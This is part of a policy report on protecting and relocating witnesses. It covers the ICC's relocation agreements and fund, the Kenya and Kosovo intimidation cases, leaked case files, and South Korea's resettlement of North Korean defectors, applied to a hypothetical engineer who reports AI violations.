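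Local protection measures need local staff, and the Court's country offices do some of this work. But the International Criminal Court's *Report of the Court on Cooperation* (2024) says the Court had been scaling down or closing its presence in Côte d'Ivoire, Georgia and parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Court also tries to strengthen national police forces. It held a training course in Uganda, and Courtroom Mail's *International Criminal Court holds a conference on victim and witness protection* reports that it brought ten law enforcement agencies to The Hague in 2024. Stronger police forces help protect witnesses from militias, but they could increase the danger to a witness who is hiding from the police.

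### The Katanga ruling

In 2008 the Court had to decide whether a prosecutor could relocate his own witnesses. The case concerned Germain Katanga, a militia leader from Ituri in eastern Congo, and an attack on the village of Bogoro in February 2003. Prosecutors had to disclose evidence to the defence before a hearing on whether Katanga should stand trial, and some of that evidence would reveal who had talked to them. The prosecutors moved several witnesses without the Registrar's approval and called this "preventive relocation."

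A pre-trial judge ordered them to stop, and the prosecutor appealed. He argued that the Rome Statute gave him his own duty to protect witnesses and the power to take whatever measures that required. On November 26, 2008, the Appeals Chamber ruled against him by three votes to two. The majority held that he may not relocate a witness on his own authority while the Registrar is considering the case or after the Registrar refuses it. If he disagrees with the Registrar, he can ask the judges to decide. In an emergency, he can ask the section to move the witness temporarily while it completes its assessment.

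The majority reasoned that a specialized, neutral office should decide on relocation because it disrupts a person's life so severely and for so long. The two dissenting judges read the prosecutor's duty to protect witnesses more broadly. Their view has some merit, because the prosecutor's staff usually know the witness best and will hear about a new threat first, and a slow assessment puts the witness at risk.

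If a prosecutor relocates witnesses himself, the defence can easily argue that he is buying their testimony. The emergency procedure seems a fair compromise, provided the court's witness section can act within hours. Verifiers who moved their own sources abroad would also be accused of buying testimony.

### How many people the Court protects

The International Criminal Court (2025) reported that by mid-September 2025 it was protecting, or had relocated, 137 witnesses and victims, up from 119 a year earlier. It estimated that they had 616 dependants, based on a historical average of 4.5 each, for a total caseload of about 750 people.

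In 2024 the Court said it was directly or indirectly responsible for about 700 people. Comparing this total with the earlier one doesn't show how quickly the caseload is growing, because between the two counts the Court reviewed all its old cases and began estimating the number of dependants. The total also tends to rise because the Court adds new cases to those from earlier years.

Only 13 witnesses testified in the year to September 2025, four of them by video link. Most of the people under protection must therefore be connected to earlier trials or to cases that have not reached trial. A family can need help for many years after a witness's few days of testimony.

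The average household in the Court's program has five or six members, compared with about two in the American program. The engineer's household of six would be ordinary for the Court. But a state that agrees to take a witness is also agreeing to take several children and perhaps a grandparent, and has to find school places and doctors for them.

### Why states sign agreements and accept nobody

By October 2024 the International Criminal Court had signed relocation agreements with 24 of its 124 member states. The Court noted "with regret" that various signatories had never received a witness, and asked them to accept "even only one family per year". It signed no new relocation agreements in the following year.

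That request is very modest. If all 24 states took one average family a year, they would take in about 130 people. The number of protected witnesses and victims rose by 18 in the year to September 2025, so places for 24 families would probably be enough for every new case, even if all of them had to leave their region. The places would also have to suit the families. A French-speaking farmer with five children, for example, may not do well in a country where few people speak French.

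Signing a relocation agreement shows support for the Court and places almost no burden on a state, because the state can still refuse each family. Often a different ministry decides whether to accept a family. Diplomats may negotiate the agreement, while immigration officials have to find a legal basis for the residence permit. If the law has no category for protected witnesses, the family may have to apply as refugees and explain to more officials why they are in danger.

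Cost is another obstacle. The Court can pay for the move and the early months, but a family may need public housing, health care and language classes for years. The state also has to check whom it is admitting, since some of the most useful witnesses are insiders who served in a militia. Police or army records from a country at war may be missing or false, and asking the witness's own government for a criminal record may reveal where the witness is going.

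Officials also know that accepting a witness's family is hard to reverse. Once the children have grown up in the new country, deporting them would be cruel, and human rights law may forbid sending the parents back into danger. The state may worry about its relations with the government the witness accused. Because the court can ask more than 120 other members, each state can hope that another will accept the family.

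States rarely explain their refusals in public, so it is hard to say which of these reasons matters most. Confidentiality protects the families by hiding where the Court might send them, but it also makes refusing easier, because voters and other governments may not know which states have signed and done nothing.

Without enough willing signatories, the Registry spends what it calls "significant resources" finding a solution for each case. In the year to September 2025, the section sent states 75 requests for cooperation, more than a third of the 206 main judicial requests the Registry transmitted. The court does not break down the 75 requests, and some probably concerned matters other than relocation.

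### The Special Fund for Relocations

In April 2010 the Registrar set up a fund to remove one obstacle to relocation, the cost to the receiving state. According to the International Criminal Court's *Report of the Audit Committee on its Twenty-Second Session* (2025), the fund covers this cost for states that are willing to take in people at risk but cannot afford to. Richer states contribute the money, which can also help the receiving state build up its own protection service.

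The International Criminal Court's *Performance Audit Report on Trust Funds* (2025) gives the fund's accounts for five years.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Balance at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €125,000 | €180,254 | €1,851,392 |
| 2021 | €130,000 | €154,766 | €1,826,626 |
| 2022 | €416,166 | €580,722 | €1,662,070 |
| 2023 | €142,072 | €96,000 | €1,708,142 |
| 2024 | €657,722 | €236,673 | €2,129,191 |

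The fund spent about €250,000 a year on average, so the balance at the end of 2024 would last more than eight years at that rate. It took in more than it spent over the period, while the Court was pleading with states to accept a single family. A lack of money in this fund therefore can't be the main reason for the shortage of places. More likely, the money goes unspent because states offer too few places.

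The fund's rules may have been part of the problem. The Registrar updated them in 2023, and the Court said the change was meant to allow more flexible use of donations for the direct costs of relocation. Spending more than doubled in 2024 but was still far below the 2022 level, so it is too early to credit the new rules. Internal auditors examined the fund in 2025 and made seven recommendations, all rated medium risk.

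These accounts cover only a small part of what protection costs. The Court pays the section's staff and much of its casework from the regular budget. The fund also lets a rich state give money instead of taking in witnesses, and a poorer state that accepts the money may be close to the country the witness fled.

### Returning people to normal life

The Court has a Relocation Task Force to work on the moves, and it tries to return protected people to a normal life. For most families this means work, schools, a secure right to stay and eventually an income that does not come from the Court.

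The International Criminal Court also has a practical reason to want relocated families to support themselves. It separates households that need money and active management from those it has relocated successfully and follows from a distance. Each family that moves into the second group frees staff for a new one. But a family that has stopped calling can look settled when it has in fact given up on the Court, so staff have to find out why it stopped. The Court's statistics do not show how many families support themselves.

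### The Kenya cases

The Court faced its worst witness interference in its Kenya cases. More than 1,100 people died in the violence that followed the disputed presidential election of December 2007. In January 2012 judges sent four men to trial, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who had been on opposite sides in the violence. The two then formed an alliance. In March 2013 Kenyans elected Kenyatta president and Ruto his deputy, so witnesses against them would be testifying against the leaders of their own country.

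The prosecution dropped its first case that month, against Francis Muthaura, a former head of the civil service. A key witness had withdrawn a crucial part of his account and admitted taking bribes. The prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, said other people who might have given important evidence had died or were too frightened to testify.

The case against Kenyatta ended in December 2014. One important witness had refused to testify and another had admitted lying. Bensouda also accused the Kenyan government of withholding records she needed, and judges later found that it had failed to cooperate.

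Ruto's trial opened in September 2013, alongside that of Joshua Sang, a radio presenter. The first witness testified under a pseudonym, with her face hidden and her voice distorted. People on Kenyan social media and blogs soon circulated what they claimed was her name. By the time the prosecution finished presenting its evidence, 17 witnesses who had agreed to testify had withdrawn.

Prosecutors tried to use the earlier statements of some witnesses who had changed their stories or stopped cooperating. The trial judges allowed this, but the Appeals Chamber ruled that the Court could not apply a new rule on such statements to a trial that had already begun. In April 2016, two of the three trial judges ended the case. One found the remaining evidence too weak, and the other declared a mistrial because of witness interference and political meddling. They did not acquit the men, so a prosecutor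 could in theory charge them again.

The International Criminal Court issued warrants for three Kenyans accused of bribing witnesses or trying to. Paul Gicheru, a lawyer, surrendered in 2020 and denied the charges, but he died in 2022 before the judges reached a verdict. The Court still lists the other two as wanted, Walter Barasa since 2013 and Philip Bett since 2015. Barasa, a journalist, had worked as a go-between for the prosecutors, so he already knew people who were talking to the Court.

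Moving a witness abroad does little to stop this kind of interference. Prosecutors in the Gicheru case alleged that the people behind the scheme approached witnesses through people the witnesses knew. A friend can call a relocated witness as easily as one who stayed at home. A family living on a modest allowance in an unfamiliar country may also be more tempted than before the move by an offer of money and a promise that it can safely come home.

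Some people return home despite efforts to relocate them. Ruto's lawyers had put Meshack Yebei in touch with the Court as a possible defence witness, and the Registry said it had arranged for him to live safely in a new place. He returned to his home area, where unknown people abducted him in December 2014, and he was later found dead. The prosecution claimed that Yebei had been involved in bribing its witnesses.

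Better protection might have helped, but it is hard to know how much. The defence argued that some witnesses had invented their stories to win a new life abroad, and the case against Muthaura did depend on a man who proved unreliable. An outside review that the prosecutor's office published in 2019 also criticized the office's leadership and early decisions. Interference probably destroyed some good evidence, but the prosecution also had too few witnesses whose accounts it could check.

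### The Congolese witnesses who asked for asylum

In March 2011 Congo sent four prisoners to The Hague to testify for the defence. Three were witnesses for Katanga and his co-accused, Mathieu Ngudjolo, and the fourth was for Thomas Lubanga, another militia leader from Ituri. Congo had held the men for years without trial. Floribert Ndjabu, one of the three witnesses in the Katanga case, had led the political movement linked to Katanga's militia. Those three witnesses blamed President Joseph Kabila's government for its part in the attack on Bogoro.

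Under the Rome Statute, the Court must keep such prisoners in custody and return them without delay once they have testified. But in May 2011 the men applied for asylum in the Netherlands, saying that Kabila's government would punish them for their testimony. The Court could not grant asylum, and the Netherlands did not want to accept the Court's witnesses as refugees.

The judges in the Katanga case held that the Court had to protect the three witnesses from dangers caused by their testimony, but left it to the Netherlands to decide whether they faced persecution or an unfair trial. The Court negotiated with Congo over secure detention and visits by Court staff. The judges refused to send the witnesses back until the Dutch authorities had had a chance to consider their claims.

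The Dutch government first argued that it did not have to process the asylum claims in the ordinary way, but a court in The Hague disagreed in December 2011. The men stayed in the ICC's detention center in the meantime. The fourth witness, Bède Djokaba Lambi Longa, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2012 that the Netherlands was not responsible for detention by an international court on Dutch territory. He withdrew his asylum claim and went home.

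The Netherlands rejected the other three under a clause of the Refugee Convention that excludes people suspected of very serious crimes. In January 2014 the Court's appeals judges ordered the Registrar to return them to Congo, and in June the highest Dutch administrative court allowed their removal. The Netherlands deported them on July 6, more than three years after they arrived to give a few weeks of evidence.

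They went back to prison. By 2020 Ndjabu was free, and he joined a delegation that Congo's next president sent to persuade militias in Ituri to disarm. Katanga, whom the Court had convicted as an accessory to the crimes at Bogoro, was in the same delegation. The worst fears about Ndjabu's return did not come true, but he had spent years in prison, and Kabila had left office by 2020.

These men were unusual witnesses because they were already prisoners, were suspected of serious crimes themselves, and had come on a promise that the Court would send them back. The Netherlands had stronger grounds for refusing them than it would have for refusing a shopkeeper or an engineer. But no other state offered to take them either, and the Court had brought them to Europe without knowing which state would accept them if they could not safely return.

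The Court again had trouble finding a state that would accept someone after the prosecution withdrew its charges against Maxime Mokom, a suspect from the Central African Republic, in October 2023 and he had to be released. The International Criminal Court (2025) reported that its judges refused to extradite him to his own country and decided that he would fall under Dutch jurisdiction alone from February 8, 2024. When an organization brings people to its headquarters, the host country can be left responsible for those who cannot go home.

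### US sanctions

On February 6, 2025, the United States, which is not a member of the Court, authorized sanctions against it in Executive Order 14203. By mid-September, the United States had sanctioned six judges, prosecutor Karim Khan and his two deputies. These sanctions freeze assets under American jurisdiction and prohibit Americans from providing money, goods or services to those sanctioned. According to Justice Info's *After the ICC Assembly, the elephants remain in the room*, the sanctions were among the big problems the Court's member states refused to address at their December 2025 meeting. Later that month, the State Department sanctioned two more judges.

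According to ULAG, a Ukrainian human rights group, the Court's member states dismissed Khan on July 24, 2026, after a long investigation into allegations of sexual misconduct.

No public report appears to identify a witness who lost protection because of the sanctions, and the Registrar, who runs the protection program, was not among the officials sanctioned by September 2025. The evidence that the sanctions harmed organizations around the Court is stronger. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that they severely affected human rights groups, some of which the United States had targeted directly, and hampered the groups' work for victims. Frightened witnesses often contact such groups first, so the Court may never learn about some people it could have protected.

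The sanctions also take up the Court's time and money. In 2024, before the order, the Court's Presidency devoted much of its diplomatic effort to the threat of sanctions. The International Criminal Court's *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2025) records that the Registrar briefed the committee in a closed session and that a task force had begun contingency measures. The committee warned that the measures could be expensive and that the pressure might last.

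Protection is vulnerable to this pressure because it depends on ordinary services. A bank that fears American penalties might refuse to transfer a family's rent, even if the law allows it. A government that has signed a relocation agreement but never used it also has another reason to delay accepting witnesses. The Court's reports do not show that either has happened, but they probably would not describe a payment that could reveal where a family lives.

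Hackers may endanger witnesses more directly than sanctions do, because one stolen file could contain many families' addresses. In June 2025 the Court detected a "sophisticated and targeted" cyberattack, its second in two years, and said it had contained it. Much of the money for better computer security has come from voluntary contributions. The budget committee expects these to run out, and the Court will then have to pay from its regular budget.

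## Witness intimidation at the Yugoslavia tribunal and the Kosovo court

People in Kosovo have often been able to work out witnesses' names without anyone stealing them from a court. Two courts in The Hague have tried former commanders of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), the guerrilla force that fought Serbian rule in 1998 and 1999. Many Kosovo Albanians regard these men as heroes, and several went on to run the country. Many of the witnesses against them came from the same towns and villages, and some had served in the same units.

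### Why a pseudonym fails in a village

The Kosovo court protects witnesses with pseudonyms, face and voice distortion, and closed sessions. It also delays its video stream by 45 minutes so that staff can cut out a name that someone says by mistake, according to the Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Live update* (2026). These measures work well against strangers, but the people most likely to harm a witness from a village already know him and can recognize him from his story.

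Suppose a man testifies under a pseudonym that KLA soldiers took him from his home one night in July 1998 and held him in a barn. Perhaps forty of the 2,000 people in his village spent time in KLA custody, and five were in that barn. If he adds that his brother died there, he is the only person who fits the description. The judges could keep such details out of the public record, but those details make his account believable and give the defense something to check.

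A closed session hides the details of testimony from the public, but the accused still hears them, and neighbors may notice that the witness was away that week. Closed sessions also make the trial harder for outsiders to judge. Periskopi's *When will the final decision be made for former KLA leaders* (2025) reported that monitors of the Kosovo court's largest trial complained about how many witnesses testified in closed or edited sessions. By November 2025 the judges had issued 11 decisions on publishing private testimony, covering 19 witnesses, according to the Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Weekly Press Briefing* (2025). The judges presumably weighed the danger before publishing anything, but witnesses who testify in closed session cannot be certain that their testimony will stay private.

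Courtroom measures can still persuade people to speak. Courthouse News reported that most of the former prisoners who testified at the Kosovo court's trial of Salih Mustafa, who had led a KLA unit near Pristina, did so anonymously because they were afraid. The judges convicted him, and they might not have had enough evidence if every witness had been required to testify by name.

### The Haradinaj trials

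Ramush Haradinaj commanded Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) forces in western Kosovo and later served briefly as prime minister. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a temporary court that the UN created in 1993, tried him with two other KLA members, Idriz Balaj and Lahi Brahimaj. The charges included murder, torture and the forced deportation of civilians. On April 3, 2008, the judges acquitted Haradinaj and Balaj of all charges. They convicted Brahimaj of torture and sentenced him to six years in prison.

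The trial ended without testimony from two witnesses whom prosecutors considered important, because both feared for their safety and refused to testify. One, Shefqet Kabashi, had told investigators that Balaj and Brahimaj beat prisoners at a camp in Jablanica while Haradinaj was present, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. The other had been a prisoner there.

In July 2010 the appeals judges ordered a partial retrial, the first in the tribunal's history. They found that intimidation had "permeated the trial" and that the trial judges had not done enough to counter it, according to a later ICTY decision. The majority accepted that each ruling on the missing witnesses might have been reasonable by itself, but found that together, in a trial where witnesses were so frightened, the rulings had been unfair to the prosecution.

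Judge Patrick Robinson dissented. IWPR's *Partial Retrial for Ex-Kosovo Leader* quotes his view that appeals judges should not decide how many extensions a trial court should grant, "whether one, two, or 100".

The appeals judges based their ruling on what the trial judges had failed to do, and did not find that Haradinaj, Balaj or Brahimaj had threatened anyone or asked others to do so. Haradinaj still went back into custody because of threats that no court had attributed to him, and again faced charges on which one court had already acquitted him. His lawyers said they could not have foreseen the decision after such an "unambiguous acquittal".

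Kabashi did appear at the retrial, but he avoided many of the prosecutors' questions. The tribunal gave him two months in prison for his earlier refusal to testify. On November 29, 2012, the judges acquitted all three men of the remaining charges. They accepted that KLA members had abused prisoners at Jablanica, but they found no proof that the three accused had shared a criminal plan.

Haradinaj may have been acquitted a second time because fear kept witnesses from giving evidence that would have convicted him, or because the evidence was never strong enough. Kabashi's original statements support the first explanation, but he never repeated them in a way that the defense could fully test. The retrial also took place more than twelve years after the events, so even a willing witness would have remembered less.

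The tribunal did punish one person for interfering with a witness in the case. Bajrush Morina, an adviser to Kosovo's culture minister, pressed a protected witness not to testify against Haradinaj. The witness was in another country, but Morina knew where to find him and traveled there to meet him. In December 2008 the tribunal convicted both Morina and the minister, Astrit Haraqija, of contempt. The appeals judges upheld Morina's conviction the following July but reversed Haraqija's, according to JURIST's *ICTY appeals chamber rules on interfering with Haradinaj witnesses* (2009).

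### The death of Agim Zogaj

Agim Zogaj was a KLA member at Klečka, where he reportedly guarded prisoners, and he kept daily notes of what happened there. He became the main witness against Fatmir Limaj, a former KLA commander and member of parliament. EULEX, the European Union's rule of law mission in Kosovo, was prosecuting Limaj and nine others. According to Eurasia Review's *Kosovo War Crimes Witness To Be Buried Today*, Zogaj told EULEX prosecutors in 13 statements that Limaj had ordered him to execute people.

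Prosecutors called him Witness X, but his name became public. He re-entered EULEX's protection program in July 2011, according to Kosovo 2.0, a magazine that later investigated the case. He died in late September in a park in Duisburg, Germany.

German police concluded after an autopsy that Zogaj had killed himself. His family said that someone had pressured him into suicide, and published a letter, dated about two weeks before his death, in which he accused EULEX of wanting him dead. The letter shows how little he trusted the people protecting him, but it is not evidence that they harmed him. The UN's human rights office said it was difficult to establish why he had apparently taken his own life, according to UN News' *UN urges better protection programme after Kosovo war crimes witness found dead*.

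JURIST's *UN urges witness protection program in Kosovo* (2011) reported that at least one other witness decided not to testify after Zogaj died. The head of EULEX acknowledged in an open letter that witness protection in Kosovo was "not satisfactory". Courts later acquitted Limaj.

Whether Zogaj's death was a suicide or a murder, a frightened witness might draw the same conclusion, because the program had failed to keep its most important witness alive. The witness who withdrew probably cared less about the police findings than about the fact that everyone knew who Witness X was. In Germany, Zogaj was far from the people he had accused, but he still had to live with the damage his testimony had done to his reputation at home.

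### Why the Kosovo court sits in The Hague

Kosovo's parliament created the Kosovo Specialist Chambers in 2015 to try former KLA members. The court is part of Kosovo's legal system and applies its criminal law, but it sits in the Netherlands, with judges and prosecutors from other countries. Prishtina Insight (2026) attributes this arrangement to doubts that Kosovo's own courts could try men so many people admire. Earlier intimidation of witnesses in KLA cases was another reason.

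Judges who live in The Hague don't have to worry about the defendant's supporters knowing where their children go to school, and witnesses testify in a building that those supporters cannot easily surround. But most witnesses go home afterwards, and Kosovo has fewer than two million people. Witnesses are more likely to be recognized there than in other small states, because families are large and a stranger in a new town soon has to explain whose relative they are.

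Kosovo's own courts still hear witness intimidation cases. In July 2026 a court in Pristina cleared Sami Lushtaku, a wartime commander and later a mayor, and seven other people of obstructing justice and intimidating witnesses, according to Prishtina Insight's *Mayor Acquitted of Obstructing Justice in Kosovo War Crimes Trial* (2026). Prosecutors had accused Lushtaku of forcing two of his co-defendants in a war crimes case to change their testimony. The accusation may have been wrong or the evidence poor, so the acquittal doesn't prove that Kosovo's courts are too weak to handle such cases.

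### The boxes in the hallway

In September 2020 somebody left boxes of confidential documents in the hallway of the KLA War Veterans' Organisation in Pristina. Its chairman, Hysni Gucati, and his deputy, Nasim Haradinaj (a different man from Ramush Haradinaj), held press conferences about the files and urged journalists to publish extracts. Euronews (2022) reported that they also called witnesses "traitors", "spies" and "collaborators".

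Most of the papers were correspondence of the task force that had investigated the KLA before the court existed, some of it from 2014. Justice Info found in *Kosovo* that the papers named witnesses from Kosovo, Serbia and Albania, in some cases with exact addresses and phone numbers. The files identified hundreds of people, including potential witnesses. Some of them had only answered an investigator's questions six years earlier and might never have testified.

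Prosecutors charged the two men with obstructing officials, intimidating witnesses, retaliating against them and violating the secrecy of proceedings. In May 2022 the judges convicted them of everything except retaliation, and sentenced each to four and a half years in prison and a fine of €100. In February 2023 the appeals judges overturned an obstruction conviction, upheld the other convictions and cut each sentence by three months, according to Courthouse News.

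The sentences may discourage the next person who finds such a box, but people in Kosovo who had learned the names would still know them. No one appears to have publicly identified the person who delivered the files. That person presumably had access to the originals or to a copy, and the court could not reassure its witnesses that the leak had been stopped without knowing who it was.

### Later obstruction cases and Hashim Thaçi

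Hashim Thaçi was the KLA's political leader, then prime minister and later president of Kosovo. He resigned in November 2020 to face war crimes charges in The Hague. His trial led to two more obstruction cases.

In the first case, the court sentenced Haxhi Shala to three years in prison in February 2025 and also imprisoned Sabit Januzi and Ismet Bahtijari, all for trying to persuade a witness not to testify. Shala has since returned to Kosovo to serve the rest of his sentence under conditions. In July 2026 the court's president refused for the second time to let him take a short holiday in Albania.

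The second case was against Thaçi himself. Between April and November 2023, while he was in detention, he gave visitors confidential information about witnesses and sent instructions through them on how the witnesses should testify. One visitor, a KLA veteran named Fadil Fazliu, told a witness to deny having received any messages from Thaçi if prosecutors asked, according to News' *Kosovos former President Thaci sentenced to 17 months for obstructing justice* (2026). Prosecutors relied on court-authorized secret recordings of the visits, records from a printer in the detention center, and documents they had seized in Kosovo.

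On November 17, 2026, Judge Christopher Gosnell convicted Thaçi on nine of eleven counts and sentenced him to 17 months. Prosecutors had asked for six years, according to the Tirana Times article *Hague Court Adds 17 Months to Kosovo's ex-President Thaci's 25-Year Sentence*. Thaçi told the judge, "This is politics, not justice."

| Defendant | Former role | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
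| Hashim Thaçi | President | 17 months in prison |
| Bashkim Smakaj | Head of the intelligence agency | 12 months, already served |
| Fadil Fazliu | KLA veteran | 12 months, already served |
| Hajredin Kuçi | Justice minister | One month, suspended |
| Isni Kilaj | Mayor and KLA commander | Acquitted |

The court also sentenced Thaçi to 25 years on September 16, 2026, for murder, torture and other war crimes. According to *Mbrojtja e Thaçit rezervon të drejtën për të apeluar dënimin për pengim* (Genita C, 2026), his lawyer argues that he has already served the 17-month sentence for obstruction, because he was in detention when the court notified him of the obstruction warrant in December 2024. She also objects to the judge's order that he serve the two sentences separately.

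Neither judgment is final. Both sides filed notices of appeal in the war crimes case at the end of November. In the obstruction case, the deadline for those notices is January 18, 2027, according to Albeu's *The Appeals Court in The Hague sets January 18* (2026). The court may also lose some of its powers, because Kosovo's parliament voted on October 6, 2026, to curb them by amending the law on the Specialist Chambers.

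### The defense's case for knowing its accusers

Thaçi had information about the witnesses because a fair trial required the prosecutors to share evidence with him. A person facing 25 years in prison needs to know who is accusing them, and many defendants never threaten anyone, so telling future defendants less would be unfair to many of them.

Suppose a witness says he saw a commander beat a prisoner one night in 1998. If the defense knows his name, it can find out whether he was working in Germany at the time, whether his family has a land dispute with the commander's, and whether he accused someone else when he first spoke to investigators. Without the name, the defense lawyer can only ask general questions and hope he contradicts himself. A prosecutor might find the same problems, but has less reason to look. The International Criminal Court's Kenya cases showed that some witnesses do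 lie.

The ICTY appeals judges applied this principle in Haraqija's favor in his contempt case, even though he was accused of intimidating a witness. Much of the evidence that he had sent Morina to the witness came from statements Morina made outside the courtroom, and Haraqija's lawyers never had a chance to question Morina about them. The judges held that a conviction could not rest decisively on such evidence.

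Courts usually compromise by delaying disclosure of a witness's name, then forbidding the defense to pass it on. The delay leaves less time for threats, but also less time for the defense to investigate. Even an honest defense investigator can expose a witness by accident. If she asks around a village whether a particular man was at home in July 1998, people there will soon guess why she wants to know.

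### Files and disclosure as points of exposure

Moving a witness makes them harder to find, but their name remains in the case file. If the file leaks, the people accused in it learn who talked and can retaliate against relatives who stayed behind. If it also contains the new address, the move no longer hides the witness.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can open the file. If each of them had a 1% chance of leaking it in any given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak within ten years would be about 87% with 20 people (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and about 39% with five. The 1% is invented, and real leaks are not independent, but the calculation shows why a small access list matters so much for a file that has to stay secret for decades. The task force's letters were up to six years old when they reached the hallway. Whoever receives a letter also has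 a copy that the sender can't control.

A body that took evidence from the engineer at the hidden data center should therefore keep her name out of the inspection file and refer to her by a code. One or two people could hold the key. The officers who relocate her should keep her new address in a separate system that investigators cannot open, so that a leak from one office would not reveal both who she is and where she lives. Logs of who opened or printed each document would help to trace a leak, as the printer records did in Thaçi's case, but only after the information had got out.

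Disclosure to the accused is harder to limit, but it matters less while the engineer's evidence is only a tip for inspectors. Her government could fairly demand some protection against false tips, and an independent panel could check the evidence for the government without telling it who supplied the photographs. If prosecutors later charged an official with hiding the site, that official would have a much stronger claim to know her name, unless the case relied entirely on what the inspectors found.

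The engineer should hear about this possibility before she hands anything over. The Kosovo court could secretly record Thaçi and convict him because it had him in custody. Nobody would have that kind of control over a government that learned her name from a disclosed file.

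## South Korea's resettlement of North Korean defectors

South Korea's program for people from a hostile state is far larger than the CIA's or the International Criminal Court's, and the government publishes its rules and many of its results. By the end of June 2026, South Korea had admitted 34,600 North Koreans, according to the Ministry of Unification, which manages most of the program. Most brought no secrets, but South Koreans call all of them defectors.

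Arrivals peaked at 2,914 in 2009 and had dropped to 1,047 by 2019. They fell to 63 in 2021, after North Korea sealed its border during the pandemic, then partly recovered to 196 in 2023, 236 in 2024 and 223 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, 63 people arrived, compared with 96 a year earlier. A ministry official blamed tighter controls on the Chinese border and in the countries that defectors travel through, according to The Korea Times' *63 N. Korean defectors arrive in S. Korea in 1st half* (2026).

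The program does little to get people out of the North. Ahn Chan-il, who heads a research center on North Korea, says in Asia Today's *‘귀순용사→북향민’ 30년간 이름만 다섯개* that most newcomers follow a relative who is already in the South. He says brokers charge up to 100 million won a person, or about $77,000 at the October 2026 rate of roughly 1,290 won to the dollar. At the maximum fee, bringing out the engineer's household of six would cost about $460,000 before housing costs.

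### Screening by the intelligence service

New arrivals first go to a center run by the National Intelligence Service, which tries to establish whether they are really North Korean and whether any of them is a spy. *탈북민 임시보호기간 평균 62일* (조, 2026) reports that the average stay from 2016 to 2025 was 62 days, about a month below the legal limit. When two North Korean soldiers captured in the war in Ukraine reached Seoul in September 2026, the service began questioning them too. According to Seoul Shinmun's *국정원, 한국 온 북한군 조사* (2026), the government would probably wait for the results before deciding who would protect them.

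Screening can go badly wrong, as it did with Yu Woo-sung, a defector who worked for Seoul's city government. In 2013 prosecutors charged him with spying, relying mainly on a statement from his sister, whom the intelligence service had held for months without a lawyer. She retracted the statement, Chinese border records in the case turned out to be forged, and the courts acquitted him of spying. The screeners had missed that he was an ethnic Chinese from the North, and the courts did convict him of fraud for claiming benefits reserved for Koreans. A program that questions relatives of someone who reports AI violations should give them a lawyer and set an end date for the questioning.

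### Hanawon and citizenship

After screening, defectors spend 12 weeks at Hanawon, a training center where they learn how to live in the South. *Inside Hanawon* (Ji, 2022) describes a compound with high walls and barbed wire that offers basic education and vocational courses, including one for a cook's license. The ministry has traditionally housed women and men at separate sites. Only four men arrived in the first half of 2026, and the ministry had already decided to merge the sites, according to *As N. Korean defector arrivals drop, Seoul opts to merge Hanawon*.

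South Korea's *Protection of Defecting North Korean Residents and Support of Their Settlement Act* (1997) requires applicants to have had their home, family and work in the North and not to have taken another nationality. A council of officials reviews each application for protection. The unification minister normally decides, but the head of the intelligence service decides cases that could seriously affect national security.

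South Korea's constitution defines the whole peninsula as national territory, so the government already treats North Koreans as citizens. Defectors don't need visas, and officials enter them in the family register and give them a resident number. But for years officials registered them at the address of Hanawon, the government's resettlement center, so any employer who knew the code could tell from digits in the number that they were defectors. The law now lets them change their numbers.

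Citizenship has not protected everyone. In November 2019 the government sent back two fishermen five days after capturing them at sea, because it believed they had murdered 16 crewmates. A court later found four former senior officials guilty over the deportation but imposed no punishment. *6 rescued North Koreans repatriated by sea* (Kim, 2026) reports that when the authorities rescued seven North Koreans from a drifting boat in November 2026, one chose to stay and the other six sailed home.

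### Housing, cash and work

The government arranges a rental apartment and subsidizes it. It also pays a basic grant, which it raised to 9 million won for a single person in 2023, as The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Unification Focuses on Managing North Korean Defector Households in Crisis* reported. The cabinet approved another increase for 2025, according to The Korea Times (2024), and the grant is now 15 million won. The other amounts below come from the Ministry of Unification's *Settlement Support for North Korean Defectors*.

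| Support for a single person | Won | Dollars, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic grant | 15 million | $11,600 |
| Housing subsidy | 16 million | $12,400 |
| Incentives for training, a qualification or a job | Up to 25.1 million | $19,400 |
| Additions for age, disability, long illness and some children | Up to 15.4 million | $11,900 |

The grant and housing subsidy together total about $24,000, less than the CIA paid the Does in a single year at their highest stipend. South Korea used to give more cash without conditions. In 2002 a single arrival could expect a basic grant of about 29 million won. From 2005 the government shifted money toward people who trained for work and kept a job, partly because lump sums had often gone to brokers.

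South Korea has also shifted from paying employers to paying workers. Employers could once claim half the wages of a defector who arrived before November 29, 2014, up to 500,000 won a month for four years. Newer arrivals can open a savings account in which the state matches their deposits in full, and the Ministry of Unification (2021) set out plans to extend these accounts to the self-employed. Seoul's city government planned to add 100,000 won a month in 2026 for defectors who had stayed in work for at least a year, and 150,000 won after three years, according to The Asia Business Daily.

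The current act, which the Ministry of Unification (2024) administers, also has articles on recognizing academic degrees and professional qualifications earned in North Korea. The engineer would need a similar procedure, in which an official who knows both her names certifies her degree under the new one.

### Police officers and the five-year limit

A defector who leaves Hanawon gets help from one of 25 regional Hana Centers, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), and from a police officer responsible for their safety. The ministry lists 900 such officers. That is more than one for each of the about 800 people who have arrived in the past five years, but the officers also look after earlier arrivals and have other police work. Most defectors get calls and visits, while a few prominent ones have guards around the clock.

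The officers also watch the people they protect, and some defectors would rather be left alone. Protection at a defector's residence normally lasts five years, and the ministry can extend it. When it ends, defectors keep their citizenship and ordinary welfare, but officials may no longer notice when a household is in trouble.

Han Sung-ok, who arrived in 2009, was found dead with her six-year-old son in their Seoul apartment in July 2019. They had apparently been dead for about two months, and the apartment had almost no food in it. Police could not establish the cause of death. The ministry has since begun monthly checks on households in crisis, and in 2023 it raised the lifetime limit on emergency living expenses from 3 million won to 5 million ($3,900).

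### Rewards for valuable information

Defectors who bring useful information or equipment can also receive a reward. In 2017 the government raised the maximum from 250 million won to 1 billion, now about $773,000. The new scale allowed up to 1 billion won for important intelligence, a warship or a combat aircraft, 300 million for a tank or guided missile, and 50 million for smaller weapons. According to Business Recorder, the government meant the increase to attract members of the North's elite, many of whom feared they could not make a living in the South.

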